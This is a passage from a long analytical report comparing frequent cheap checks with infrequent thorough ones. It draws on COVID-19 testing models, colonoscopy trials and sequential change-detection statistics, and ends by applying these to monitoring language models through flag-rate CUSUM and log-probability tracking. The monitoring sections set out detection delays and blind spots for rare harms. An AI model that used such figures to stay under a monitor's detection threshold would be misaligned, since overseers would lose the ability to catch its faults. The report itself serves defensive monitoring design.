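Antigen tests prevented far more infections than PCR once both had the same budget. Forde and Ciupe assumed that a PCR test cost $50 and an antigen test $5, so the money that tested a tenth of the population each day by PCR could test everyone daily with antigen tests. Daily antigen testing held total infections over the half-year to 1.22% of the population, barely more than the 1% who had the virus at the start, while PCR with results in a day allowed 19.4%. Most of the antigen test's advantage therefore came from its price. Antigen tests every three days would use a third of the budget and still hold infections to 5.4%, but weekly antigen tests let them rise to 30%. One reason is that the antigen test in this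 model can detect an infection for only 4.6 days, so a test on the same day each week would miss about a third of infections.

*Identifying optimal COVID-19 testing strategies for schools and businesses* (Lyng, Sheils and colleagues, 2021) found that sensitivity was much more important. The researchers simulated an institution of 1,500 people for 100 days and treated sensitivity as a fixed probability of finding an infectious person, whatever the stage of infection. Some strategies used pooling, in which a laboratory runs one test on a mixture of several people's samples and retests each person if it is positive. The table gives results for a community with few infections and includes the cost of confirming positive results.

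| Test | Frequency | Results | Fall in infections | False positives in 100 days | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **98% sensitive, pools of 30** | Every 3 days | Immediate | 99.7% | 255 | $6.20 |
| **98% sensitive, pools of 5** | Weekly | Immediate | 92.6% | 112 | $4.21 |
| **60% sensitive** | Every 3 days | Immediate | 58.2% | 5,034 | $10.22 |
| **98% sensitive** | Every 14 days | Immediate | 56.1% | 58 | $8.73 |
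| **98% sensitive, pools of 5** | Every 3 days | After 2 days | 50.3% | 246 | $8.96 |

The 60%-sensitive test every three days did about as well as the 98%-sensitive test every two weeks. It was cheaper per test, but its false-alarm rate was 10%, and confirming thousands of false positives made it more expensive overall. Using the weaker test every day would reduce infections further, but it would cost $20 per person per day, or $30.11 with confirmatory tests. With confirmatory tests, the total for 1,500 people would be about $45,000 a day, which Lyng and colleagues warn institutions may not be able to afford. Pooling samples for a sensitive test was a cheaper way to test often, as long as the results came back quickly.

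The models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about which infections a weak test misses. In the model by Larremore and colleagues, the rapid test misses people before they become infectious and after they have stopped being infectious. Most of those misses do no harm, and a later test can detect an early infection once the virus has grown. In the model by Lyng and colleagues, a 60%-sensitive test misses 40% of infectious people every time, including those at their most infectious. Real tests seem to fall in between. Forde and Ciupe cite a field evaluation of one rapid test that found 85.7% of infections with high viral loads and 36.4% of those with low loads. An average of the two figures would be a poor guide for screening, because a miss matters only when isolation could still prevent transmission.

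Detecting an outbreak is easier than detecting every infected person. In early 2021 Australia had very few cases, and the government wanted to find each workplace outbreak quickly. *Rapid prototyping of models for COVID-19 outbreak detection in workplaces* (Abell, Zachreson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple model built to advise the government. As in the earlier calculation for cheap checks, the chance that every test misses shrinks with each repetition. With one infected worker and a sensitivity of 0.65, three testing days all miss the outbreak only 4.3% of the time. If the virus spreads, a miss becomes even less likely because there are more infected workers to detect. In the model, daily testing had a better than 95% chance of detecting an outbreak within a week at every sensitivity tried. Like the delay formula, the model assumes independent misses and no false positives. A more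 detailed version allowed for shift patterns. Employees who came in less often took fewer tests, which reduced the chance of detection, but more frequent testing could still compensate for a less sensitive test.

Brook, Northrup and colleagues (2021) compared the three properties more directly in *Optimizing COVID-19 control with asymptomatic surveillance testing in a university environment*. They simulated 20,000 people to advise the University of California, Berkeley. Their baseline was a sensitive test twice a week with results in a day, and they measured how much it reduced the number of people each case infected. Making the test less sensitive, by raising its detection limit a hundredfold, lost 18% of that reduction, and one extra day of delay lost 16%. Testing once a week instead of twice lost nearly 48%, more than the other two losses combined.

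In the Berkeley model, isolating people with symptoms was nearly as effective as the best testing. If everyone with symptoms isolated within about a day of noticing them, the university would avoid about 13,100 infections in 50 days, compared with 13,500 to 14,000 under the three best testing regimes. This comparison depends on how many infections cause symptoms, which was uncertain. Testing was more valuable if many infections caused no symptoms.

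### Slow results and overloaded laboratories

A slow test is least useful where something else would soon reveal the infection. *Preventing COVID-19 outbreaks through surveillance testing in healthcare facilities* (Litwin, Timmer and colleagues, 2022) models a psychiatric hospital with 60 inpatients and 80 staff. The hospital already isolated people with symptoms, tested them and traced their contacts. Testing patients on arrival reduced the probability of an outbreak (at least three new infections within ten days) by 26%. Adding weekly tests for everyone raised the reduction to 49%, and twice-weekly tests raised it to 67%. These figures assume immediate results. With a two-day delay, the extra tests were almost useless, because many infected people had developed symptoms by the time the result arrived.

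Test sensitivity and participation both had a large effect in the hospital model. Raising participation from 60% to 100% reduced the probability of an outbreak by 24% with weekly testing and by 91% with daily testing. People who refuse tests can start an outbreak however often everyone else gets tested, so frequent testing is partly wasted without high participation. False alarms determined how disruptive the programme was. When the false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the average number of people in quarantine quadrupled.

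The delay formula treats turnaround as fixed, but more frequent testing can lengthen it, because a laboratory that receives more samples than it can process builds up a backlog. Skittrall (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, modelled this with turnaround times from a public health laboratory in Cambridge, England, between April and June 2020. Shortening the interval between tests prevented more transmission until the interval reached five days, when demand exceeded the laboratory's capacity and the delays removed most of the benefit. The same happened when the programme offered weekly tests to half the population. Keeping demand slightly below capacity worked better than running as many tests as possible.

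Practical problems of this kind reduced the estimated benefit tenfold. Skittrall calculated that daily, sensitive tests with rapid results and full cooperation would prevent 70% of transmission. A realistic national programme would prevent only 7%, because it would test people weekly, send samples to a central laboratory by courier, and lose some people at each stage who did not attend or isolate. Daily rapid tests with the same attendance would prevent 25% if people tested themselves and 32% if laboratory staff tested them. The rapid test was less sensitive but avoided the courier and the queue.

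Testing can also change how people behave. In Skittrall's model, the realistic programme reduced transmission by 6.7% if people with minor symptoms continued to isolate. If the existence of screening reassured all of them enough to stop isolating, transmission rose by 13.7% overall. The programme would then appear slightly more successful, because there would be more infectious people to find.

One remedy for slow results is to use each positive test to find other cases. In the Berkeley model, twice-weekly tests with a ten-day turnaround prevented only about 510 infections in 50 days. When the university also traced 90% of each detected person's infectious contacts and isolated them within a day, the figure rose to more than 8,600. The detected person had already infected others by the time the result arrived, but isolating those contacts could still keep them from spreading the infection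 further.

### What happened in practice

Nearly all the evidence about the frequency and sensitivity of COVID-19 testing comes from simulations. In *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies published through 2022. Only six dealt with how often to test, while more than half were about the testing procedure, such as how many samples to pool. Litwin and colleagues described high-quality evidence about the benefits of surveillance testing as sparse.

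Real testing programmes were large but poorly suited to measuring cause and effect. By October 2021, Berkeley had given more than 440,000 tests to over 60,000 people. For much of the 2020–2021 academic year, undergraduates in university residences had to test twice a week. The university also used daily symptom questionnaires, encouraged people to install a contact-tracing app, and later required vaccination. It had no comparable campus without testing, so its case numbers cannot show how many infections the tests prevented or whether a different schedule would have worked better.

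China's mass testing raises a similar problem. Under its "dynamic zero" policy, residents of affected areas took regular PCR tests, and officials adjusted the frequency as the outbreak changed. Liu and colleagues report that Shanghai still had more than 600,000 infections between March and June 2022, about 90% of them without symptoms. The outbreak might have been larger without testing, and testing everyone detects many infections that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the high count doesn't show that testing failed.

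The field evidence for delay is stronger than the field evidence that frequency is more important than sensitivity, a claim that still rests mostly on modeling. Delays are better documented because laboratories record their turnaround times. In late April 2020, English laboratories developed backlogs after the government began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities. In July 2020, a single event at which many people caught the virus overwhelmed Berkeley's testing resources.

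### How screening can appear to work when it does not

Researchers have compared a weak, repeated test with a thorough, infrequent one in a randomised trial for bowel cancer, a much slower disease. Cancer screening depends on the preclinical detectable period, which runs from when a test could first find the disease to when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. If this period lasts *D* years and a perfect test takes place every *T* years, the test catches a share *D*/*T* of cases when *D* is shorter than *T*, and all of them when *D* is longer. When *D* is longer, extra tests only help to find the disease earlier or, if the test is imperfect, to catch cases that other tests missed.

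The period is long for bowel cancer. Most bowel cancers start as polyps, which are benign growths in the bowel. Polyps that become cancerous take 10 to 15 years to do so, according to *Was ist gesichert in der Vorsorge des kolorektalen Karzinoms?* (Bretthauer, 2025). A doctor can find and remove polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Germany therefore recommends a colonoscopy only every ten years. That interval would not work for an infection that clears within two weeks.

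A long detectable period makes it harder to tell whether screening works. Suppose a man has a cancer that will cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70, whatever doctors do. Without screening, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a test finds the cancer at 63, he survives for seven years after diagnosis but still dies at 70. The five-year survival rate for patients like him would rise from 0% to 100%, though none of them would live longer. Lead-time bias is this increase in measured survival that comes only from diagnosing the disease earlier.

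Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers spend longer in the detectable period. Suppose two types of tumour are equally common, and one is detectable for a year before it causes symptoms and the other for four years. A perfect test every four years would find all the slow tumours but only a quarter of the fast ones, so 80% of the tumours it found would be slow. Patients whose cancers were found by screening would then do better than other patients even if treatment had no effect. A perfect annual test would find every tumour of both types. Infrequent testing therefore tends to miss the fastest-developing cases, and outcomes in the cases it finds overstate its benefit.

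Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Bretthauer notes that early-detection programmes often increase the number of cancer diagnoses. Colonoscopy can reduce the number because doctors can remove polyps before they become cancerous.

*Colonoscopy and fecal immunochemical testing versus usual care* reports early results from a Swedish trial that assigned 278,280 people aged 60 to one colonoscopy, two rounds of stool tests or no screening. After a median of 4.8 years, the rate of early-stage cancers was 38% higher in the colonoscopy group than among its controls. It was 19% higher in the stool-test group, although chance could explain that difference. Neither group differed clearly from its controls in the total rate of cancer. Screening would produce this pattern if it led to earlier diagnoses, but finding more early cancers is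 not enough to establish that anyone will live longer as a result.

To avoid these biases, researchers can randomly assign people to groups and count deaths from the disease among everyone invited to screening. Follow-up starts at the same point for both groups, so an earlier diagnosis alone doesn't improve the result. The count includes deaths from fast-growing cancers that the test missed. It also includes deaths among people who ignored the invitation, because those who accept screening tend to be healthier to begin with.

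### Repeated stool tests against one colonoscopy

The Spanish trial COLONPREV followed this design, comparing an invitation to a single colonoscopy with invitations to a stool test every two years. The stool test, FIT, detects traces of blood. It has fairly low sensitivity for early cancers and is even less sensitive to polyps, which often do not bleed. Anyone with a positive result then had a colonoscopy, so the trial compared a thorough examination for everyone with a cheap test used to decide who needed one. Nearly 30% of people who took the repeated tests had at least one positive result.

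Castells, Quintero and colleagues (2025) reported the ten-year results in *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening*. The trial randomly assigned 57,404 people aged 50 to 69 in Spain to be invited for either a colonoscopy or stool testing, and the main analysis covered about 53,000 of them. After ten years, 55 people in the colonoscopy group had died of bowel cancer, a risk of 0.22%, compared with 60 in the stool-test group, a risk of 0.24%. The researchers tested whether the stool test was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin of 0.16 percentage points. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval put the stool-test group's risk 0.10 points higher, so the stool test met this standard.

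Participation explains much of the result. Only 31.8% of people in the colonoscopy group had any screening, compared with 39.9% in the stool-test group. Brenner and Hoffmeister (2026), in *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening*, report that 20.1% of the colonoscopy group had a colonoscopy and 11.7% took the stool test instead. In the stool-test group, 39.4% took the stool test and 0.5% had a colonoscopy.

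These percentages allow an estimate of how effective stool testing had to be for its programme to prevent as many deaths as the colonoscopy programme. The estimate assumes that similar people accepted each test. If *x* is the benefit of taking part in stool testing as a fraction of the benefit of a colonoscopy, the two programmes break even when 0.201 + 0.117*x* = 0.005 + 0.394*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.71. Stool testing could therefore give each participant nearly 30% less benefit and still prevent as many deaths overall. If everyone had accepted the test they were offered, stool testing would have had to benefit each participant as much as a colonoscopy.

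Some evidence suggests that colonoscopy did more for the people who had one. Among those who followed their assigned programme, 0.02% of the colonoscopy group died of bowel cancer, compared with 0.11% of the stool-test group. Bretthauer urges caution about these figures because the difference was not statistically significant and people who follow a programme differ in other ways from those who don't. The two groups as a whole had similar rates of bowel cancer, 1.13% and 1.22%.

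Repeated testing also depends on people continuing to take part. Bretthauer reports that participation in the stool tests fell from over 30% in the first round to under 20% over the next four. Someone who skips a round misses the repeat test that is supposed to make up for the test's low sensitivity. A colonoscopy requires people to attend only once, although it is more unpleasant and carries a small risk of bleeding or perforation.

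Participation depends heavily on how a programme works, so another country might get a different result. People in COLONPREV had to make an appointment at a local screening office for either test. Brenner and Hoffmeister point out that well over 60% of people take the stool test in several national programmes that post it to their homes, including those in the Netherlands and Denmark. In NordICC, a trial that compared an invitation to colonoscopy with no screening, 60.7% of those invited in Norway accepted but only 22.9% in the Netherlands did. Many countries also set a higher threshold for a positive stool test, up to 120 micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool compared with 15 to 20 in COLONPREV. This leads to fewer unnecessary colonoscopies but more missed disease.

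The margin of 0.16 percentage points was also wide for such a rare outcome, nearly three-quarters of the colonoscopy group's death rate. In NordICC, 0.28% of people invited to colonoscopy had died of bowel cancer after ten years, compared with 0.31% of those not invited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If colonoscopy had an equally small effect in Spain over ten years, even a useless alternative could have passed the non-inferiority test. COLONPREV is good evidence that the two programmes led to similar numbers of deaths in their first decade, but weaker evidence that both prevented many deaths.

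Ten years may be too soon to compare colonoscopy with the stool test. Brenner, Sergeev and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, examined a similar Norwegian trial of sigmoidoscopy, which inspects only the lower part of the bowel. Differences in deaths began to emerge only after 9.5 years, and they were about four times as large after 12 years as after 10. This would make sense if much of the benefit comes from removing polyps that would have taken a decade or more to become cancers. In that case, a ten-year comparison would favour the stool test, which mainly finds cancers that already exist.

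*Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) extended NordICC to 13 years for 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden. The American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, reports fewer cases of bowel cancer but still no significant reduction in deaths from it. This may be partly because there were fewer deaths in the unscreened group than the researchers had expected. Trials in Sweden and the United States that include both colonoscopy and stool testing should report their main results towards the end of the decade.

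## How can repeated weak checks be combined without too many false alarms?

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms, which the cost formulas for cheap checks left out. Instead of investigating every alarm, an operator can keep a running total of the evidence from many weak checks and act only when it passes a threshold, though choosing that threshold is difficult.

### Why a fixed 5% threshold eventually fails

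A conventional statistical test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the actual data if nothing has changed. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 gives each test a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an operator runs such a test on fresh data every hour, the chance of having had no false alarms is 29% after one day (0.95²⁴) and 0.6% after 100 hours.

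Many dashboards instead recalculate the p-value from all the data collected so far. Successive results then overlap, so false alarms build up more slowly, but one is still certain eventually if monitoring never ends. After *n* observations, random variation has typically moved the running total away from its expected value by a distance proportional to √*n*. The 5% test raises an alarm when the total is about twice that distance away. Each time *n* grows a hundredfold, the newer data outweigh the older data, so the total gets an almost fresh chance of crossing the limit, and endless monitoring provides an unlimited number of these chances.

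*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes how repeated checks produce false positives in A/B testing, where companies compare two versions of a product on live users. Stopping a test the first time its p-value falls below a fixed level gives a false positive rate of 100% in the long run, and the rate can more than double within 10,000 samples. In 10,000 simulated comparisons between identical groups, reported in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), repeated conventional tests also pushed the false positive rate towards 100%. A method that spreads an allowed 5% false positive rate over a planned series of checks stayed at 5%, but it needs an end date, which open-ended monitoring doesn't have. In language model monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a rolling test with the same weakness as repeated conventional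 tests raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Factories use the Shewhart chart, one of the oldest monitoring methods, for quality control. It raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside set limits. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), this gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. The chart therefore suits faults that do all their damage at once. It is slow to detect small, lasting changes because it ignores the evidence from earlier measurements.

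In 1954 Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps that evidence. The operator specifies how likely each observation *x* is before the change, *f*₀(*x*), and after it, *f*₁(*x*). Each observation then gets a score, ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive if the observation is more likely after the change. The running total *W* starts at zero, and each new score updates it:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + score of observation *n*).

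The operator raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold, *b*. Because *W* cannot fall below zero, a long healthy period doesn't build up a deficit that would delay detection of a later fault.

Suppose a classifier normally flags 1% of a model's answers, and the operator wants to detect a doubling to 2%. A flagged answer scores ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693, and an unflagged one scores ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102, so about 68 unflagged answers cancel one flagged answer. If the model gives 1,000 answers an hour and the operator updates the total hourly, an hour with *m* flagged answers scores 0.703*m* − 10.15. In the invented run below, the fault begins at the start of hour 4 and the threshold is 13.8.

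| Hour | Flagged answers | Score for the hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | −2.42 | 0 |
| **2** | 16 | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| **3** | 9 | −3.82 | 0 |
| **4** | 18 | +2.51 | 2.51 |
| **5** | 21 | +4.62 | 7.12 |
| **6** | 17 | +1.80 | 8.93 |
| **7** | 23 | +6.02 | 14.95 (alarm) |

Hour 2 was slightly unusual by chance, and hour 3 cancelled its effect. None of the four hours after the fault began would have reached the threshold on its own.

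### How long detection takes

A lower threshold finds faults sooner but raises more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of some noisy measurements rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations later, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112. Collecting 60 observations takes two months at one a day, or one second at 60 a second.

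The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, γ, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. Setting the threshold to ln(γ) guarantees an average run length of at least γ. After a change, the total rises by an average of *K* per observation, where

*K* = Σ *f*₁(*x*) ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)),

with the sum taken over all possible observations. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation gives about whether the change has happened. The total has to climb from about zero to ln(γ), so

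detection delay ≈ ln(γ)/*K* observations.

No other method can do much better than CUSUM when γ is large. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the proof to Lorden, who judged methods by their average detection delay when the timing of the change and the data before it are least favourable. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides later showed that it is exactly optimal by the same standard.

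The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so raising γ from one million to ten million makes false alarms ten times rarer but lengthens the delay by only 17%. The information per observation, *K*, matters much more, because halving it doubles the delay.

For the classifier above, *K* is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039. If γ is one million, ln(γ) is 13.8 and detection takes about 3,500 answers. For a rarer harm, whose rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 answers, *K* falls to about 0.0000039 and detection takes about 3.6 million answers. Both cases require about 70 flagged answers, but these take a thousand times as long to accumulate when the harm is rarer. A service that handles 10,000 answers a day would detect the common harm in under nine hours and the rare one in almost a year. A person reading 200 answers a day would need 49 years to detect the rare one.

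These figures are cautious, especially the delay of 3.6 million answers for the rare harm, because one million answers is only the guaranteed minimum for the average interval between false alarms. When nearly every observation is uninformative, a threshold of 13.8 gives several hundred billion answers between false alarms, so the operator can safely lower it. With an actual average of one million, detecting the common problem would take about 1,800 answers. For the rare harm, a service that produces a million answers a day and accepts one false alarm a year would still need about 1.6 million answers.

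### Information per dollar

If a check costs *c* dollars, detecting a fault costs about *c* ln(γ)/*K*, so the better check is the one with the higher *K*/*c*, or information per dollar. This comparison takes false alarms into account, unlike the earlier rule of choosing the smallest *c*·*k*, which used only price and sensitivity.

The $100 cheap check, with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, provides 0.30 units of information (*K*) per run, or 0.0030 per dollar. If the $50,000 audit wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time, it provides 4.2 units, or 0.000084 per dollar. The cheap check therefore provides about 36 times as much information per dollar. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it provides only about five times as much. At 20% it provides no information, because it raises alarms equally often whether or not there is a fault. For the same reason, *K* is zero for a fault in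 the check's blind spot.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Some operators may prefer a test that limits the chance of ever raising one, however long they watch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which uses public posts about ChatGPT to raise alerts, calls such a test anytime-valid. If the limit is 5%, the operator can look at the results after every observation and stop at any time without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

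Many tests that combine repeated checks use e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one if nothing has changed. We can think of it as the result of a bet. Suppose an operator starts with $1 and bets that the flag rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Each flagged answer doubles the money, and each unflagged answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair.

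The chance that the $1 ever becomes $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were 6%, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would leave with at least $1.20 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result. If an operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α dollars, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

E-values are also easy to combine. If a suspicious first week leads an operator to collect a second week of data, the operator can multiply the two weeks' e-values. According to Ramdas and Wang, p-values are difficult to combine here because the second week's data were collected only as a result of the first week's finding. However, e-values designed to grow quickly over repeated studies may detect less than a good p-value in a single study of fixed size. Johari and colleagues took a related approach, using p-values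 that remain valid whenever the user stops collecting data. A commercial platform with thousands of clients adopted them in 2015.

However, a single long-running bet is slow to detect a fault that begins late. During 100,000 healthy answers, the bet in the example would lose almost all its money. If the flag rate then doubled, the bet would need about 80,000 more answers to reach $20, whereas CUSUM would need about 3,500.

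In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this by starting new bets as the data arrive. In one version, the operator bets a fresh dollar at every observation and raises an alarm when the combined money reaches γ dollars. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the expected total grows by at most a dollar per observation, so a false alarm takes at least γ observations on average. The method needs no exact model of the data before and after the change. For example, it can look for a shift in the average of any score bounded between 0 and 1.

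These guarantees are measured in checks, not elapsed time. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict whether borrowers will repay, and its detector runs for an average of at least 1/α checks before a false alarm. At α = 0.05, that is at least 20 months with monthly checks. Hourly checks would guarantee only 20 hours, so more frequent checks require a stricter threshold.

### When real data break the guarantee

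Most of these guarantees assume that the order of the observations carries no information while the system is healthy. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested this assumption on models that forecast data such as electricity, traffic and weather, using an anytime-valid monitor to decide when the models needed to adapt. At a 5% error level, about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, most of them many times.

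Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real data can change without anyone corrupting them. But when Han and Qu gave the full system artificial data that contained no change, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they fed independent random scores directly into the same monitor, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The forecasting system was therefore producing scores that broke the monitor's assumption. E-detectors did no better on the original data, raising alarms in all 135 runs even at much stricter thresholds.

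The false alarms also did damage, because each one triggered an automatic response that made the forecasting model adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the model's error to 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor on fault-free data and reporting how often it raises an alarm, instead of relying on the theoretical guarantee.

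Conversations with a language model can also violate the assumption that observations are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends modelling each observation given the ones before it, because successive interactions are often related. For example, one user who sends a hundred similar prompts could produce a burst of flags that CUSUM would count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. An operator could reduce this problem by counting each user once, or by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Both adjustments discard some information, so detection takes longer.

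### Skipping checks when nothing looks wrong

Faults are rare, so most checks are made on a healthy system. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) proposes making fewer checks when there is little sign of a fault. The method continually estimates the probability that a fault has already begun. It skips observations while that probability is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm when it passes an upper one. The estimate rises slightly with each skipped observation, because a fault could have begun in the meantime, so observations eventually resume. In simulations, the method used up to 25% fewer observations before the fault with about the same detection delay, or up to 70% fewer with a 10% longer delay.

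This method requires an estimate of how often changes occur. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) removes that requirement with a modified version of CUSUM. The running total can fall below zero, and the monitor takes no observations while the total is negative. Each skipped observation adds a fixed amount to the total until it returns to zero. If reassuring evidence takes the total to −0.5 and the fixed amount is 0.1, the monitor skips five observations. Stronger reassuring evidence leads to a longer break. For the same threshold, the modified version never raises an alarm earlier than ordinary CUSUM, so skipping doesn't increase false alarms.

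In the simulations, using half the observations added only a small delay, and using a quarter added about six time slots. Skipping the same share at random performed considerably worse. Each simulated observation carried about 0.28 units of information, close to the 0.30 of the cheap check with a 2% false-alarm rate. If the results carried over to that check, skipping three-quarters of 2,000 checks would save $150,000 a year, but the added delay of six 4.4-hour slots, or about 1.1 days, would cause $88,000 a year in extra harm. The saving would be smaller if most faults began during breaks in checking, for example because the operator released updates at quiet times.

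### What false alarms cost

False alarms also take time to investigate. If investigating one costs *a* dollars, and a healthy system triggers an alarm at a fraction *f* of checks, each check costs *c* + *f*·*a* on average. The earlier formulas still work with this figure in place of *c*. The table applies it to the $100 cheap check, assuming that the operator spends $5,000 investigating each alarm and always learns whether a fault is present.

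| False-alarm rate | Effective cost per check | False alarms in 2,000 checks | Best interval | Yearly cost at best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $100 | 0 | 7.6 hours | $229,000 |
| **2%** | $200 | 40 | 10.8 hours | $324,000 |
| **20%** | $1,100 | 400 | 25 hours | $760,000 |

Even the last row costs much less than the $2.92 million for audits at their best interval, but the cheap check contributes nothing to that saving. With a false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 20%, its alarms carry no information, and the operator could save $100 per check by choosing at random when to investigate. The cost in that row is low because we assume that a $5,000 investigation always gives the right answer. If each alarm led to a $50,000 audit instead, the cheap check would lose its advantage over scheduled audits at a false-alarm rate of about 12%, assuming equal turnaround.

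Combining checks can reduce the number of investigations. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, each alarm from the cheap check scores 2.30 in CUSUM and each clean result scores −0.20. With a threshold of 2.5, the operator investigates when two alarms occur within 11 checks of each other, or about two days. At 2,000 checks a year, this rule reduces false alarms from 40 a year to fewer than 7 and increases the mean delay from 0.8 days to 1.8. It saves about $167,000 on investigations, but the longer delay causes about $80,000 of additional harm.

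If the operator can change the interval between checks, checking less often and investigating every alarm is slightly better in this example than waiting for a second alarm. It would cost $324,000 a year, compared with about $368,000 for the two-alarm rule at its own best interval. The two-alarm rule becomes cheaper once an investigation costs more than about $10,000.

Repeated screening causes false alarms in medicine too. Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analyses of eighteen rapid antigen tests and RT-PCR for COVID-19 quarantine*, calculated the chance that a healthy person would get a false positive if people took each test just often enough to prevent an outbreak. Over two weeks, this chance ranged from 0.45% to 15.5% across the 18 rapid tests, compared with 1.3% for PCR.

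Wells and colleagues also report results from offshore oil platforms, where a positive test meant isolation and a helicopter transfer to shore. Workers took 1,714 rapid tests, of which five were positive and two of those were false. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.12%, but two of the five transfers were unnecessary. For every $10,000 a transfer costs, false alarms at this rate add about $12 to the price of each test. The researchers considered a false positive less disruptive than a missed infection that led to an outbreak.

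The formula *c* + *f*·*a* is accurate only if people investigate the fortieth false alarm as carefully as the first. People tend to take alarms less seriously after many false ones, which is called alert fatigue. In the running example, with four real faults a year, about 9% of investigations would find a fault at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 1% would at a rate of 20%. If staff came to ignore half of all alarms, the check's effective sensitivity would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the mean delay would roughly double, adding about $73,000 of harm a year.

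There is little direct evidence of how many false alarms bring people who monitor AI models to that point. Even if people take every alarm seriously, alarms can queue up, as samples did in overloaded COVID-19 laboratories. If each false alarm takes a week of an engineer's time, at $5,000 a week, 40 a year would occupy one engineer for most of the year, and 400 would need at least eight engineers. With fewer engineers, real alarms would wait behind false ones, and each extra day of waiting would cost $80,000 a year.

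An operator can therefore set the threshold according to how many investigations the staff can complete. If they have time for ten false alarms a year and the monitor runs 2,000 checks a year, false alarms must average at least 200 checks apart. They would average 50 checks apart if staff investigated every alarm, and about 300 under the two-alarm rule.

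## How well do cheap checks of AI models work?

The worked example used invented figures for the cheap check's price, sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but researchers have measured similar quantities for real checks. Some checks repeatedly send a model the same prompts to detect changes in its answers. They can cost less than a dollar a year, but they cannot show whether a change is harmful. Others screen live conversations for harm. These cost more, and their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of harm.

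### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities along with the answer. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token. For example, if an update lowers the probability of the most likely token from 60% to 58%, someone could read the difference almost directly from the log-probabilities, but would need thousands of answers to notice it without them.

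Log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests and may send successive requests to different hardware, and both slightly affect the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore compare averages in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their check repeatedly sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, collecting, for example, ten responses from an earlier period and ten from a later one. It averages each token's log-probability within each group and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic, *S*, is the mean of these differences over all the tokens.

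A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than chance would explain. The check pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the original *S*. If the model has not changed, the split into earlier and later responses is no different from a random split, so small p-values are rare.

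To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They trained some versions further, for 1 to 512 steps, and altered others by adding random noise to the weights or deleting some of them. They compared their method with two more expensive ones. One compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a test of a changed model gives a higher score than a test of an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

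| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
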